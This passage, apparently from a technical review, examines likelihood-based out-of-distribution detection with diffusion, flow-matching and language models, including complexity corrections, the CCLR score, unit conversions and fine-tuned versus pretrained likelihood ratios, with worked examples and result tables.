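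Both shortcuts have a weakness for OOD detection because they rely on predictions learned from in-distribution data, whereas Hutchinson's estimator is unbiased for any input. A predictor that is accurate for CIFAR-10 photographs may be wrong for house numbers, and its errors could raise or lower the AUROC for reasons unrelated to the model's density. Anyone who uses a shortcut in a detector should first compare it with the full integral on some OOD images.

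### Tighter bounds from a cascaded model

Lower bits per dimension are also possible without a new estimator. A cascaded diffusion model generates a small image, then enlarges it with further diffusion models. Its likelihood is normally intractable because computing it requires integrating over all the small images that could lead to the same large one. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-Preserving Maps* (Li, Basri and Kluger, 2025) avoids this integral by splitting the image with a transform that loses no information and doesn't change volumes.

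One such transform uses Haar wavelets, which turn each 2 × 2 block of pixels into a scaled average and three differences. For CIFAR-10, this gives a coarse 16 × 16 image with 3 channels and a detail image of the same size with 9 channels, which together hold the original 3,072 values. Each image has only one coarse version $z_1$ and one detail version $z_2$, so

$$\log p(x) = \log p(z_1) + \log p(z_2 \mid z_1)$$

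Each term on the right still needs a diffusion ELBO, so the total is a bound rather than an exact likelihood. The wavelet model reached 2.35 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.49 for VDM, a single-scale diffusion model with a similar design. On 64 × 64 ImageNet it reached 2.95, slightly better than TarFlow.

A second version uses a Laplacian pyramid, which stores a CIFAR-10 image as 3,840 values. The argument is weaker here because real images fill only a 3,072-dimensional part of the larger space. The model's density there is a proper density over images only if the model puts all its probability on that part, which an ordinary diffusion model is not guaranteed to do.

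The team then tested the models as OOD detectors, with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data. They applied the typicality test to single images and estimated the bound from 20 random samples.

| OOD data | VDM | Pyramid version | Wavelet version |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Constant images | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Uniform noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On SVHN, the improvement over VDM is large, but the experiment doesn't show whether it comes from the better fit or the split into scales. The score of 0.74 is still well below the 0.93 to 0.95 that Serrà and colleagues got in 2019 by subtracting FLIF file sizes from much weaker models' likelihoods. Li and colleagues didn't combine their likelihoods with a complexity estimate or a background model, so their test doesn't show whether such a correction would still help.

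### Nats, bits per dimension and bits per byte

Software usually returns log-likelihoods in nats, which use natural logarithms, while file sizes are in bits. Densities also depend on the scale of the data. Suppose a flow assigns a log-density of 34,155 nats to a 64 × 64 colour image whose values are scaled to lie between −1 and 1. Dividing by ln 2 (0.693) gives 49,275 bits, and dividing that by the image's 12,288 values gives 4.01 bits per value. The negative log-density is therefore −4.01 bits per value.

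Multiplying the density by the width of a brightness level, 1/128 on this scale, turns it into a probability. This adds $\log_2 128 = 7$ bits per value to the code length, so the image takes 7 − 4.01 = 2.99 bits per dimension, TarFlow's average. Since an uncompressed value takes one byte, this is also 2.99 bits per byte. The whole image would compress to about 36,700 bits, or 4,600 bytes.

Forgetting the 7 bits shifts every score by the same amount, which affects the threshold but not the ranking. Mixing nats with bits is worse because it can change the ranking. A file size in bits subtracted from a negative log-likelihood in nats counts 1.44 times as much as it should.

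### Models trained for better samples

The best image generators mostly don't train on the true ELBO. The usual loss weights errors equally across noise levels, or uses weights chosen for image quality, because the true weights emphasise fine detail that people barely see. One can still compute the true ELBO afterwards, but the result may be useless. When Li and colleagues switched to an architecture and weighting designed for sample quality, their images improved, but the bound on CIFAR-10 rose from 2.35 to 10.31 bits per dimension with wavelets and from 2.36 to 9.55 with the pyramid. Both new bounds are above the 8 bits per dimension needed to store the raw pixels.

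The reweighted loss can also be used as a score, but changing the weights can change how it ranks images. For example, a photograph might have denoising errors of 5 at low noise and 4 at high noise, while an image of a house number has errors of 2 and 6. With weights of 3 and 1, the photograph's total loss is 19 and the house number's is 12, so the house number looks more familiar. With weights of 1 and 2, the losses are 13 and 14, and the order reverses. Reweighting can therefore partly correct for image complexity, and subtracting a file size as well might correct for it twice.

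Goodier and Campbell (2023), in *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, use a score of this kind. They replace the squared errors with absolute errors, weighted by a factor that rises from 0.5 at the lowest noise level to 1.5 at the highest. They call the result an ELBO, but after these changes it no longer bounds the log-likelihood. It may still be a good OOD score, but the theory of likelihood ratios doesn't directly apply to it.

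Guidance changes a model's samples without retraining by moving each prediction away from what the model would produce without a prompt or class label. This makes images match the prompt better and vary less. *STARFlow* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives the effect for a flow with Gaussian predictions. If the predictions with and without the label have the same variance and means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_u$, guidance of strength $\omega$ moves the mean to $\mu_c + \omega(\mu_c - \mu_u)$. With $\mu_u = 0$, $\mu_c = 1$, a variance of 1 and $\omega = 3$, the new mean is 4. A value of 1, the most likely one under the trained model, is now three standard deviations from the mean, and its log-density is 4.5 nats below the peak. One can compute a density for the guided predictions, but it describes a deliberately distorted version of the data, so a detector should use the unguided model.

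Preference tuning causes a different problem in language models. It trains a model to produce answers that people or a reward model rate highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model $p_0$. The tuned model still gives exact probabilities. But the best possible solution to that training problem, for a reward $r$ and a penalty of strength $\beta$, is

$$p_{\text{tuned}}(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

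so the log-ratio between the tuned model and the original is $r(x)/\beta$ minus a constant. It measures how highly the reward model would rate the text. A model fine-tuned by maximum likelihood on in-distribution text is the better numerator for an OOD detector.

### Scoring a code instead of the pixels

In many large image models, an autoencoder first compresses the image into a smaller array of numbers, called a code, and the generative model learns the distribution of these codes. STARFlow, a TarFlow successor with up to 3.8 billion parameters, uses an autoencoder that reduces a 256 × 256 image to a 32 × 32 grid. If the grid has four channels, a common choice, the code has 4,096 values, compared with 196,608 in the image.

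The density of the code is exact, but subtracting a PNG size from it isn't a valid complexity correction, because the file size includes fine pixel detail that the code mostly leaves out. At 4 bits per value, the PNG file of a 256 × 256 image has about 786,000 bits, so a 10% difference in file size between two images is nearly 79,000 bits. A difference of half a bit per value in the density of their codes is only 2,048 bits. The complexity-corrected score would therefore rank images almost entirely by file size. Dividing each quantity by its own number of values wouldn't solve this, because the two would still measure different information.

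A second generative model on the same codes works much better as a divisor. Gu and colleagues give the bound that connects a code $\tilde x$ to the pixels:

$$\log p(x) \ge \mathbb{E}_{\tilde x \sim q(\tilde x|x)}\big[\log p(\tilde x) + \log p_{\text{dec}}(x|\tilde x) - \log q(\tilde x|x)\big]$$

The decoder term $p_{\text{dec}}$ is the probability of the pixels given the code, and $q$ is the encoder's distribution over codes. If two models share an encoder and decoder, subtracting one model's bound from the other's cancels both terms and leaves only the difference in $\log p(\tilde x)$. This helps because STARFlow's decoder is trained on a mixture of squared, perceptual and adversarial losses and doesn't provide a usable probability. The ratio is then well defined, but it can't detect anything the encoder discards, such as a faint change in texture.

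The choice of code also affects what the ratio can detect. *SRC-Flow* (2026) puts an exact-likelihood flow in a compact semantic space, where the density should depend more on an image's subject and less on its texture. Other models turn the image into a sequence of discrete tokens and predict them with a transformer. They give exact probabilities for the token sequence, but all images with the same tokens get the same score. With 256 tokens and a vocabulary of 16,384, the sequence holds at most 3,584 bits, far less than a PNG file of a photograph.

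### Comparing language models

Two language models can split the same text into different tokens. Suppose model A splits a 900-byte passage into 200 tokens with an average negative log-likelihood of 2.0 nats per token, and model B splits it into 250 tokens with an average of 1.7 nats per token.

| | Nats per token | Total nats | Total bits | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2.0 | 400 | 577 | 0.64 |
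| Model B | 1.7 | 425 | 613 | 0.68 |

Model B has the lower loss per token but assigns the whole passage a lower probability. A likelihood ratio should therefore use total log-likelihoods over the same text, or bits per byte. The models can't be compared token by token because they split the text into different tokens.

Even the totals only approximate the probability of the text. Most strings can be split into tokens in several ways, and a string's probability is the sum over all of them, but the usual calculation includes only the tokenizer's standard split. The missing part is usually small for ordinary prose but may be larger for misspellings, code or rare languages, which are also likely OOD inputs. A fine-tuned model and its original normally share a tokenizer, so the alignment problem doesn't arise and much of this error probably cancels in the ratio.

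Diffusion language models don't generate text from left to right. The most common kind starts with every token masked and fills them in over several steps. If each token of a text is masked independently with probability $t$, and $M$ is the set of masked positions, the cost of the text satisfies

$$-\log p(x) \le \mathbb{E}_{t,M}\Big[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i \in M} -\log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{\text{unmasked}})\Big]$$

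with $t$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. One estimates the right-hand side by averaging over many random masks. A ratio between two such models therefore has the same problems as one between image diffusion models, with an unknown gap and random error on each side. Combining one of these bounds with an exact autoregressive likelihood would leave the gap on one side only.

All these calculations need the model's probabilities. Anyone can compute them for any text if the weights are downloadable. Commercial interfaces offer much less, and what they offer changes often. In 2025, OpenAI's chat interface could return log-probabilities for the tokens that some of its models generated, with up to 20 alternatives at each position, but not for text the user supplied. Anthropic's interface returned no log-probabilities. A detector has to score the user's text, so in practice the ratio requires open-weight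 models or the provider's cooperation.

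## Does the correction work for diffusion and flow-matching models?

Diffusion and flow-matching models also tend to give simple, unrelated images higher likelihoods than images like their training data. It is less clear whether the correction fixes this. In three published tests of models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, the AUROCs after a correction were 0.964, 0.782 and 0.540, but the tests differ in almost every other respect.

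### The old failure recurs

Dauncey and colleagues trained diffusion models on several image datasets and compared the likelihoods each model gave to all of the datasets. The choice of training data had little effect on how the datasets ranked. House numbers got higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 photographs even under a model trained on CIFAR-10, as with Glow. But they computed only one term of the ELBO, $\log p_\theta(x_0|x_1)$, which measures how well the model recovers an image from its least noisy version. Fine detail dominates at that noise level, and smooth images probably have their greatest advantage there, so this test alone doesn't show that the full likelihood fails.

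Bomatter and colleagues computed the full density of a flow-matching model by solving its differential equation. When the model was trained on CIFAR-10, plain likelihood had an AUROC of 0.105 on SVHN, and the 150 images with the lowest likelihoods across the two test sets were all CIFAR-10 photographs. On damaged copies of the CIFAR-10 test images, likelihood detected added noise almost perfectly. Its AUROC was only 0.19 for altered contrast and 0.20 for Gaussian blur, which means a blurred photograph usually had a higher likelihood than a sharp one.

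Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, explain how this can happen even with a perfect denoiser. Let $D_p$ be the best possible denoiser for in-distribution images and $D_q$ the best one for OOD images, and let $m_p(t)$ and $m_q(t)$ be their average squared errors on their own data at noise level $t$. If one applies $D_p$ to both datasets, the average error on OOD images minus the average error on in-distribution images is

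$$\Delta(t) = m_q(t) - m_p(t) + \mathbb{E}_{x_t \sim q_t}\big\|D_p(x_t) - D_q(x_t)\big\|^2$$

where $q_t$ is the distribution of noisy OOD images. The squared term is the extra error from using the wrong denoiser, and it is never negative. But OOD images can be so easy to denoise that they get the lower error anyway. Suppose that the best average error is 5 for photographs and 2 for house numbers, and that using the photograph denoiser on house numbers adds 1. House numbers then average 3, still well below 5.

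This is the entropy identity in another form. Summing the squared errors over all noise levels, with the weights required for the likelihood, turns $m_q - m_p$ into the entropy gap $H(q) - H(p)$ and the squared term into $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$.

Javid and colleagues estimated both parts at individual noise levels, using networks trained on each dataset in place of perfect denoisers. House numbers were easier to denoise than CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 photographs, and the extra error from using the wrong denoiser offset only 18% to 51% of that advantage. This comes close to the measurement that Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem left to future work. But it doesn't settle whether the model or the score causes the failure, because a perfect CIFAR-10 denoiser might distort house numbers much more than the trained one does, which would make the true mismatch larger than the measured one.

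One might hope that the problem disappears at high noise levels, where fine detail no longer matters. It need not. Once noise swamps the image, the best denoiser can only return the average training image $\mu_p$, and the difference in error becomes

$$\Delta \to \mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma_q - \mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma_p + \|\mu_q - \mu_p\|^2$$

where $\mu_q$ is the average OOD image and the $\Sigma$ are the covariance matrices. SVHN has roughly the same mean as CIFAR-10 and a smaller variance, so it should have the lower error here too. This is much the same comparison of variances that Nalisnick and colleagues used to explain Glow's failure in 2018.

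The pattern also appears outside images. In a December 2025 test on molecular complexes, likelihood ranked eight of nine datasets correctly but failed on the simple one. Work on scientific regression at ICLR 2026 used the joint likelihood of an input $x$ and an output $y$. Since $\log p(x,y) = \log p(x) + \log p(y|x)$, this score also reflects how well the output fits the input, but the $\log p(x)$ term is still exposed to the same bias towards simple inputs.

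### Low-noise losses as the background model

Goodier and Campbell proposed a correction for diffusion models that needs neither a second model nor a compressor. A diffusion model's loss is an average over noise levels, and they argue that an image's complexity affects the loss most at low noise levels. When an image has little noise, the network has to distinguish noise from texture, which is easier if the image is smooth, whatever it depicts. Their Complexity Corrected Likelihood Ratio (CCLR) therefore uses the low-noise part of the loss in place of a background model.

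The loss up to noise level $k$, out of $T$ levels in total, is

$$\mathcal{L}^{<k}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=0}^{k} w(t)\,\big\|\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t) - \varepsilon\big\|_1, \qquad w(t) = 0.5 + \frac{t}{T}$$

and the score is

$$\mathrm{CCLR}_{k/T}(x) = \mathcal{L}^{<k}(x) - \mathcal{L}^{<T}(x)$$

with low values marking OOD inputs. The loss stands in for a negative log-likelihood, which is why the full loss has the minus sign.

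For example, suppose that a model is trained on clothing and $k/T = 1/5$. A picture of clothing has an average weighted loss of 0.40 at low noise and 0.10 at the other levels, so its full loss is $0.2 \times 0.40 + 0.8 \times 0.10 = 0.160$. A handwritten digit has losses of 0.10 and 0.16, so its full loss is $0.2 \times 0.10 + 0.8 \times 0.16 = 0.148$. This lower full loss makes the digit look more familiar than the clothing. The CCLR is $0.40 - 0.160 = 0.24$ for the clothing and $0.10 - 0.148 = -0.048$ for the digit, so it ranks the digit as more likely to be OOD.

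The real losses on Fashion-MNIST and MNIST follow this pattern. The digits had a lower average loss than the clothing at low noise, but a higher one at higher noise. Goodier and Campbell tested five values of $k/T$ on two pairs of datasets, with 1,000 test images from each dataset.

| In-distribution / OOD | Full loss | $k/T$ = 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/10 | 1/20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST / MNIST | 0.784 | 0.985 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
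| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.941 | 0.964 | 0.958 | 0.955 | 0.960 | 0.947 |

The paper's headline figures, 1.000 and 0.964, are the best in each row, so the choice of $k$ relied on the test data. This probably matters little, because the worst choice still gives 0.985 and 0.947. With 1,000 images per dataset, the sampling error on the CIFAR-10 figures is about 0.005, so most of the differences between settings could be due to chance.

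The choice of datasets is a more serious limitation. In both pairs, the OOD images are simpler than the training images, which is the case the correction was designed for. Goodier and Campbell also plotted losses for models trained on SVHN and MNIST, where the OOD images are more complex and the full loss already orders the averages correctly, but they reported no CCLR results for those models. They also didn't test any near-OOD pairs.

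### Is the CCLR a likelihood ratio?

The modified loss doesn't bound the log-likelihood, and the CCLR also differs from a likelihood ratio in its structure.

The ELBO of a diffusion model can be split at any noise level $k$. The terms above $k$ give a bound on the average log-likelihood of the noisy image $x_k$, up to a constant, and the terms below $k$ account for recovering the clean image from $x_k$. Subtracting the low-noise terms from the full sum would therefore leave a score for the noisy image. This score would have a clear meaning, but it would be a likelihood for images without fine detail, not a likelihood ratio.

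The CCLR subtracts averages instead of sums, which changes the result. If $\mathcal{L}^{>k}$ is the average weighted loss above level $k$, then

$$\mathrm{CCLR}_{k/T}(x) = \Big(1 - \frac{k}{T}\Big)\Big(\mathcal{L}^{<k}(x) - \mathcal{L}^{>k}(x)\Big)$$

Since the factor in front is the same for every image, the CCLR ranks images by the difference between their average losses at low and high noise. It counts the low-noise losses in the opposite direction rather than removing them, so an image that is hard to denoise at low noise looks more familiar. Apart from the weights $w(t)$, a low-noise step has as much influence as a high-noise step when $k/T = 1/2$, and 19 times as much when $k/T = 1/20$.

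That explains how the CCLR can correct for simplicity without a second model, but it also suggests that the CCLR might miss complex OOD images. Such an image has a high loss at low noise, which counts as evidence that it is in-distribution. The CCLR will miss it unless its loss at high noise rises by more. A background model trained on suitable data could avoid this problem by fitting complex OOD images well, but the in-distribution model may not fit them well at low noise.

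The published algorithm also differs slightly from the formula. It scores each image at 100 noise levels, repeats this $T/k$ times to get enough low-noise samples, and combines the repeats with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials instead of the formula's plain average. If the losses are per-pixel averages and vary little between repeats, this difference only adds a constant. Otherwise, it gives more weight to the repeats with the largest losses. As written, the algorithm needs 300 network passes per image at $k/T = 1/2$ and 2,100 at $k/T = 1/20$.

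### A baseline that does not fit its own plot

The paper reports that the full loss already separates CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 0.941. If so, there is little to correct, and the CCLR adds at most 0.023. But in the paper's plot of average losses for the same pair, CIFAR-10 has the higher loss across the noise levels, which should make its images look more OOD than SVHN images and give an AUROC below 0.5.

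The weights can't explain the difference, because a dataset with a higher average loss at every noise level also has a higher average after any positive weighting. A few CIFAR-10 images with enormous losses could raise the average while most images had low losses, but the distribution would have to be very lopsided. The plot might also come from a different training run, or the AUROC might be reversed. Flipping it gives $1 - 0.941 = 0.059$, close to the 0.083 that Serrà and colleagues found with Glow and the 0.105 that Bomatter and colleagues found with flow matching.

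A reversed baseline would change the conclusion. If only the full-loss figure is reversed, the CCLR raised the AUROC from 0.059 to 0.964, a much larger improvement than the paper claims. If both figures are reversed, it lowered the AUROC from 0.059 to 0.036 and failed. The plotted averages don't show which case is right, because the CCLR depends on the difference between each image's low-noise and high-noise losses.

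Another experiment with denoising error also suggests a low baseline. Javid and colleagues used squared denoising error alone as the OOD score and got 0.148 for CIFAR-10 and 0.122 for CIFAR-100, both against SVHN. Their experiment isn't directly comparable with the plot because they used only low to intermediate noise levels, but both indicate that house numbers are easier to denoise.

The Fashion-MNIST result is more convincing because the loss curves cross, which is consistent with both the mediocre AUROC for the full loss and the large improvement from comparing low noise with high noise. So the CCLR has one well-supported success, on a pair of greyscale datasets that older corrections also separate almost perfectly.

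### Subtracting a file size

Two comparisons from 2026 applied Serrà and colleagues' original complexity correction. Bomatter and colleagues used it with flow matching and PNG on six pairs of datasets. Javid and colleagues included diffusion likelihood and the correction as baselines on twelve pairs, including those six.

| In-distribution / OOD | Flow matching, plain | Flow matching, PNG-corrected | Diffusion, plain | Diffusion, corrected |
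|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.105 | 0.782 | 0.545 | 0.540 |
| CIFAR-10 / CelebA | 0.496 | 0.615 | 0.599 | 0.583 |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | – | – | 0.558 | 0.552 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.729 | 0.635 | 0.625 |
| SVHN / CelebA | 0.999 | 0.884 | 0.636 | 0.625 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-100 | – | – | 0.660 | 0.653 |
| CelebA / CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.224 | 0.507 | 0.510 |
| CelebA / SVHN | 0.179 | 0.077 | 0.753 | 0.755 |
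| CelebA / CIFAR-100 | – | – | 0.671 | 0.673 |
| CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | – | – | 0.480 | 0.460 |
| CIFAR-100 / SVHN | – | – | 0.481 | 0.469 |
| CIFAR-100 / CelebA | – | – | 0.484 | 0.466 |
| Average | 0.581 | 0.552 | 0.584 | 0.576 |

The averages are similar, and the correction makes the average slightly worse in both comparisons, but it changes individual AUROCs much more with flow matching than with diffusion. With flow matching, every AUROC changes by at least 0.10 and one changes by 0.68, but the large gains and losses nearly cancel in the average. With diffusion, no AUROC changes by more than 0.02.

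The flow-matching experiment is the better documented of the two. Bomatter and colleagues trained one model per dataset for 500,000 steps and solved the differential equation with an adaptive solver. Solving it took about 6 minutes per 1,000 images. They computed PNG sizes from the 32-by-32 images before normalising the colours, and expressed both likelihood and file size in bits per dimension. The 95% confidence intervals for the corrected AUROCs extend at most 0.008 either way.

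On the classic pair, CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the correction works about as well with a modern flow-matching model as it did with Glow in 2019. Using PNG, Serrà and colleagues got 0.787 with Glow, and Bomatter and colleagues got 0.782 with flow matching. JPEG2000 and FLIF worked much better than PNG with Glow and might do the same with flow matching, but Bomatter and colleagues tried only PNG.

With SVHN as the training data, plain likelihood is nearly perfect and the correction makes it worse, as Kamkari and colleagues had found with an older kind of flow. The results are worst with CelebA as the training data, where the correction lowers the AUROC on CIFAR-10 images from 0.728 to 0.224. A reversal this large suggests that the CIFAR-10 images had larger PNG files than the faces. The other results involving these datasets fit this explanation. The correction raises the score for faces under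 the CIFAR-10 model, and under the SVHN model it lowers the score less for faces than for CIFAR-10 images. But Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh found that the faces had larger PNG files. The two teams probably cropped or shrank the faces differently, and that alone may determine whether the correction helps or harms.

For house numbers under the CelebA model, the correction lowers the AUROC from 0.179 to 0.077, although subtracting file size should help if house numbers have smaller files than faces, as one would expect. The correction can bring the two average scores closer together and still worsen the ranking if it shrinks the spread of scores by a larger factor. Suppose the average house number scores 1.0 bit per dimension below the average face, and the difference for a random pair has a standard deviation of 1.1. If the scores are roughly Gaussian, the AUROC is about 0.18. Now suppose the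 correction halves the gap to 0.5 but cuts the standard deviation to 0.35 by removing most of the variation between busy and plain images within each dataset. The AUROC falls to about 0.08 because the gap is still in the wrong direction and is now larger relative to the spread.

Bomatter and colleagues also tried the ensemble score of Choi and colleagues with five flow-matching models, but it got only 0.332 on SVHN. The score relies on log-likelihoods varying more across the models for OOD images, but the variance was about the same for SVHN's house numbers as for CIFAR-10 photographs. The team suspects that flow matching gives more stable likelihoods than Glow did, which would remove the extra variance that the score needs.

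### What the near-chance results can show

The diffusion columns are harder to interpret because Javid and colleagues don't specify how they computed the likelihood, which compressor they used, or whether they ran these two baselines themselves or took the figures from the paper on EigenScore, an earlier diffusion-based detector. They write that they followed EigenScore's evaluation protocol whenever possible. For diffusion baselines in general, they used official code where it existed and otherwise the settings from the original papers.

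The plain likelihood results are already odd. Models trained on SVHN usually detect CIFAR-10 images easily by likelihood, with an AUROC of 0.980 for flow matching, but here the AUROC is only 0.635. Models trained on CIFAR-10 usually fail to detect SVHN images, with an AUROC far below 0.5, but here it is 0.545.

Random error in the likelihood estimate could account for part of this, because error unrelated to the image pulls every AUROC towards 0.5. If the scores are roughly Gaussian, lowering 0.980 to 0.635 would take random error with a standard deviation almost six times the natural spread of the scores. Careful integration of the differential equation shouldn't produce errors that large, but an ELBO estimated from very few noise levels might. However, random error can move an AUROC across 0.5 only by chance. For CelebA against SVHN, the AUROC is 0.753 for diffusion and 0.179 for flow matching,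 so the two tests must also differ systematically.

Model training is a plausible cause. Javid and colleagues used denoisers trained with EDM, a recipe designed mainly to produce good samples. Training for sample quality ruined the likelihood bound of Li and colleagues' cascaded models. A network trained this way could also rank datasets by likelihood quite differently from one trained for likelihood. But this explanation is uncertain, because flow matching doesn't maximise likelihood directly either, and Bomatter and colleagues still found the familiar pattern.

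Mismatched units could plausibly explain why the correction has so little effect. A CIFAR-10 image at 3 bits per dimension takes 9,216 bits, and a difference of 0.5 bits per dimension between two images is 1,536 bits. Subtracting file sizes in bits per dimension from likelihoods in total bits would change that difference by about 1 bit and leave the ranking almost untouched. A milder mismatch, or a likelihood estimate dominated by noise, would produce small changes like those in the table.

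A working correction should raise the AUROC for SVHN when the training data is CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, because subtracting file size should raise the scores of simple images relative to complex ones. Both figures instead fall slightly, by 0.005 and 0.012. Each test used only 500 images per dataset, which gives a sampling error of about 0.018 for an AUROC near 0.5. The errors partly cancel when both scores use the same images, but the changes are still too small to interpret.

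This baseline probably didn't test the complexity correction properly, so the averages of 0.584 and 0.576 aren't enough to conclude that the correction has no effect on diffusion models.

### Where the three tests really disagree

The tests have only one dataset pair in common, CIFAR-10 against SVHN, so only the three figures for that pair (0.964, 0.782 and 0.540) appear to conflict. Image resizing, which matters a lot for CelebA, can't explain these figures because both datasets consist of 32-by-32 images.

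Model quality probably doesn't explain the gap between 0.964 and 0.782 either. Goodier and Campbell trained an ordinary diffusion model for 100 epochs, while Bomatter and colleagues trained theirs for about 1,400 (500,000 steps on batches of 128, with 45,000 training images). If better models made corrections more reliable, as Serrà and colleagues had hoped, the model trained for longer should have scored higher. But the two tests also used different corrections, so they don't isolate the effect of model quality.

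The main difference is that PNG gives a fixed estimate of complexity from outside the model, while the CCLR takes its estimate from the same network, in the same units and with the same biases. Errors that affect all noise levels alike therefore tend to cancel. That could make the CCLR the better correction for diffusion models, and the Fashion-MNIST result supports this. But because of the problem with the CIFAR-10 baseline, nobody should rely on the 0.964 figure until someone repeats the experiment and checks the direction of each score.

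Colour encoding also matters when the complexity estimate comes from outside the model. Dauncey and colleagues converted 20 CIFAR-10 images from red, green and blue to hue, saturation and value, and calculated how much the change of coordinates alters the log-density. The shift ranged from 0.18 to 1.76 bits per dimension across images, while the CIFAR-10–SVHN gap that prompted this discussion was 1.07. Using the PNG size of the original image to correct the log-density of the converted one could therefore introduce an error larger than the effect it is meant to correct. Scaling each colour channel by a constant, as Bomatter and colleagues did, is harmless because it shifts every image's log-density by the same amount.

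None of the three tests used a ratio between two separately trained diffusion models, which would be the direct successor to Ren and colleagues' method. The denoising errors in Javid and colleagues' diagnostic suggest that such a ratio could work. The score would be the CIFAR-10 denoiser's error on an image minus the SVHN denoiser's error on the same image. With perfect denoisers, the average score at any noise level is positive for SVHN's house numbers and negative for CIFAR-10 photographs, unless the two denoisers agree, because each dataset's own denoiser has the lowest possible error on it. How easy an image is to denoise affects both errors, so its effect largely cancels. But the SVHN denoiser, which serves as the background model, was trained on the same OOD data it has to help detect. A practical detector would need a background model that fits unfamiliar images even though their type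 isn't known in advance.

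## Does the ratio between a fine-tuned and a pretrained language model detect unfamiliar text?

The ratio looks well suited to text, because language models give exact likelihoods. Anyone who has fine-tuned an open model can also use the fine-tuned copy to model the in-distribution text and the original as the background model. In 2019, Ren and colleagues suggested applying the ratio to text but didn't test it. Groups that tested it got AUROCs from about 0.005 to 1.000. Text length, which isn't a factor for images of a fixed size, probably explains a good part of that range.

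### Scrambled sentences as the background

*Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection* (Gangal, Arora and colleagues, 2019) applied the ratio to voice assistants, which need to detect requests they can't handle. The in-distribution data were commands about topics such as alarms and the weather. For OOD data, the team had people write about 4,600 sentences, such as "fix a pot of coffee", and released them as ROSTD. The team also used SNIPS, a dataset of commands with seven kinds of intent, and withheld some of the intents from training to use as OOD data. Sentences in both datasets average about seven words.

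Both models in the ratio were LSTMs. The background model was trained on the same sentences as the first, but with about half the words replaced at random. This adapts Ren and colleagues' mutations to a much larger vocabulary. The team drew the replacement words in three ways.

| Score | ROSTD | SNIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Plain likelihood | 0.954 | 0.817 |
| Ratio, all words equally likely | 0.947 | 0.900 |
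| Ratio, words drawn by frequency | 0.936 | 0.940 |
| Ratio, words drawn by square root of frequency | 0.964 | 0.927 |

On ROSTD, two of the three schemes had a lower AUROC than plain likelihood, although Gangal and colleagues write that the ratio always outperformed it. All three raised the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of OOD sentences, from 0.189 to between 0.201 and 0.422. The scheme that works best on SNIPS works worst on ROSTD, so a user without OOD examples would have trouble choosing one.

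The team got better results by also using the intent labels. They trained an LSTM to predict a sentence given its intent, then summed the likelihoods over all intents, weighted by how common each intent is. Dividing this sum by the likelihood under the best background model gave 0.982 on ROSTD and 0.958 on SNIPS.

### A pretrained model as the background

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Textual Out-of-Domain Detection without In-Domain Labels*, used a pretrained model instead of scrambled sentences. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium, a transformer with about 350 million parameters, on in-distribution text and divided its likelihood by the original model's. They also tried a much simpler correction, dividing the fine-tuned model's log-likelihood by the number of tokens. Besides ROSTD and SNIPS, they tested on question titles from Stack Overflow and snippets from web searches, withholding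 some topics as OOD.

| Dataset | Per-token likelihood | Ratio | Per-token ratio | Encoder method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD | 0.989 | 0.992 | 0.993 | 0.997 |
| SNIPS | 0.937 | 0.953 | 0.944 | 0.976 |
| Stack Overflow | 0.778 | 0.798 | 0.785 | 0.837 |
| Search snippets | 0.824 | 0.803 | 0.827 | 0.947 |

The second model adds little once the likelihood is adjusted for length. The ratio scores at most 0.020 higher than per-token likelihood, and on search snippets it scores 0.021 lower. These differences are about as large as the variation between random choices of the withheld classes.

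The last column shows results for the method Jin and colleagues proposed. It fine-tunes a small text encoder without labels, so that sentences with similar meanings form clusters, and then fits a Gaussian to the feature vectors. It beat the ratio on all four datasets, with a margin of 0.144 on search snippets.

Jin and colleagues also examined why the scrambled background model had helped Gangal and colleagues. Across the four datasets, the correlation between a sentence's log-likelihood under that model and its length was between −0.79 and −0.95. On ROSTD, the correlation with length was −0.57 for the in-distribution model and only 0.01 for the ratio. The background likelihood mostly reflected length, so dividing by it mostly removed the effect of length. Dividing the log-likelihood by the token count corrects for length more directly. With an LSTM on ROSTD, this gave an AUROC of 0.988,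 compared with 0.968 for the ratio with a scrambled background.

### The same ratio with larger models

Zhang and colleagues returned to the pretrained background model in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, which appeared at the AISTATS conference in 2025. They used Llama 2, with 7 or 13 billion parameters, and Mistral 7B, all released in 2023. If $\theta$ stands for the pretrained model's parameters and $\theta'$ for the fine-tuned model's, the score is

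$$S(x) = \frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\theta'}(x)}$$

and a high value marks a text as OOD.

Suppose a model fine-tuned on alarm-clock commands receives "wake me up at six", which is in-distribution, and "thank you", which isn't. The probabilities below are invented, and each is conditional on the words before it.

| | Pretrained model | Bits | Fine-tuned model | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wake / me / up / at / six | 1/1024, 1/4, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 | 18 | 1/16, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/8 | 10 |
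| thank / you | 1/64, 1/2 | 7 | 1/128, 1/2 | 8 |

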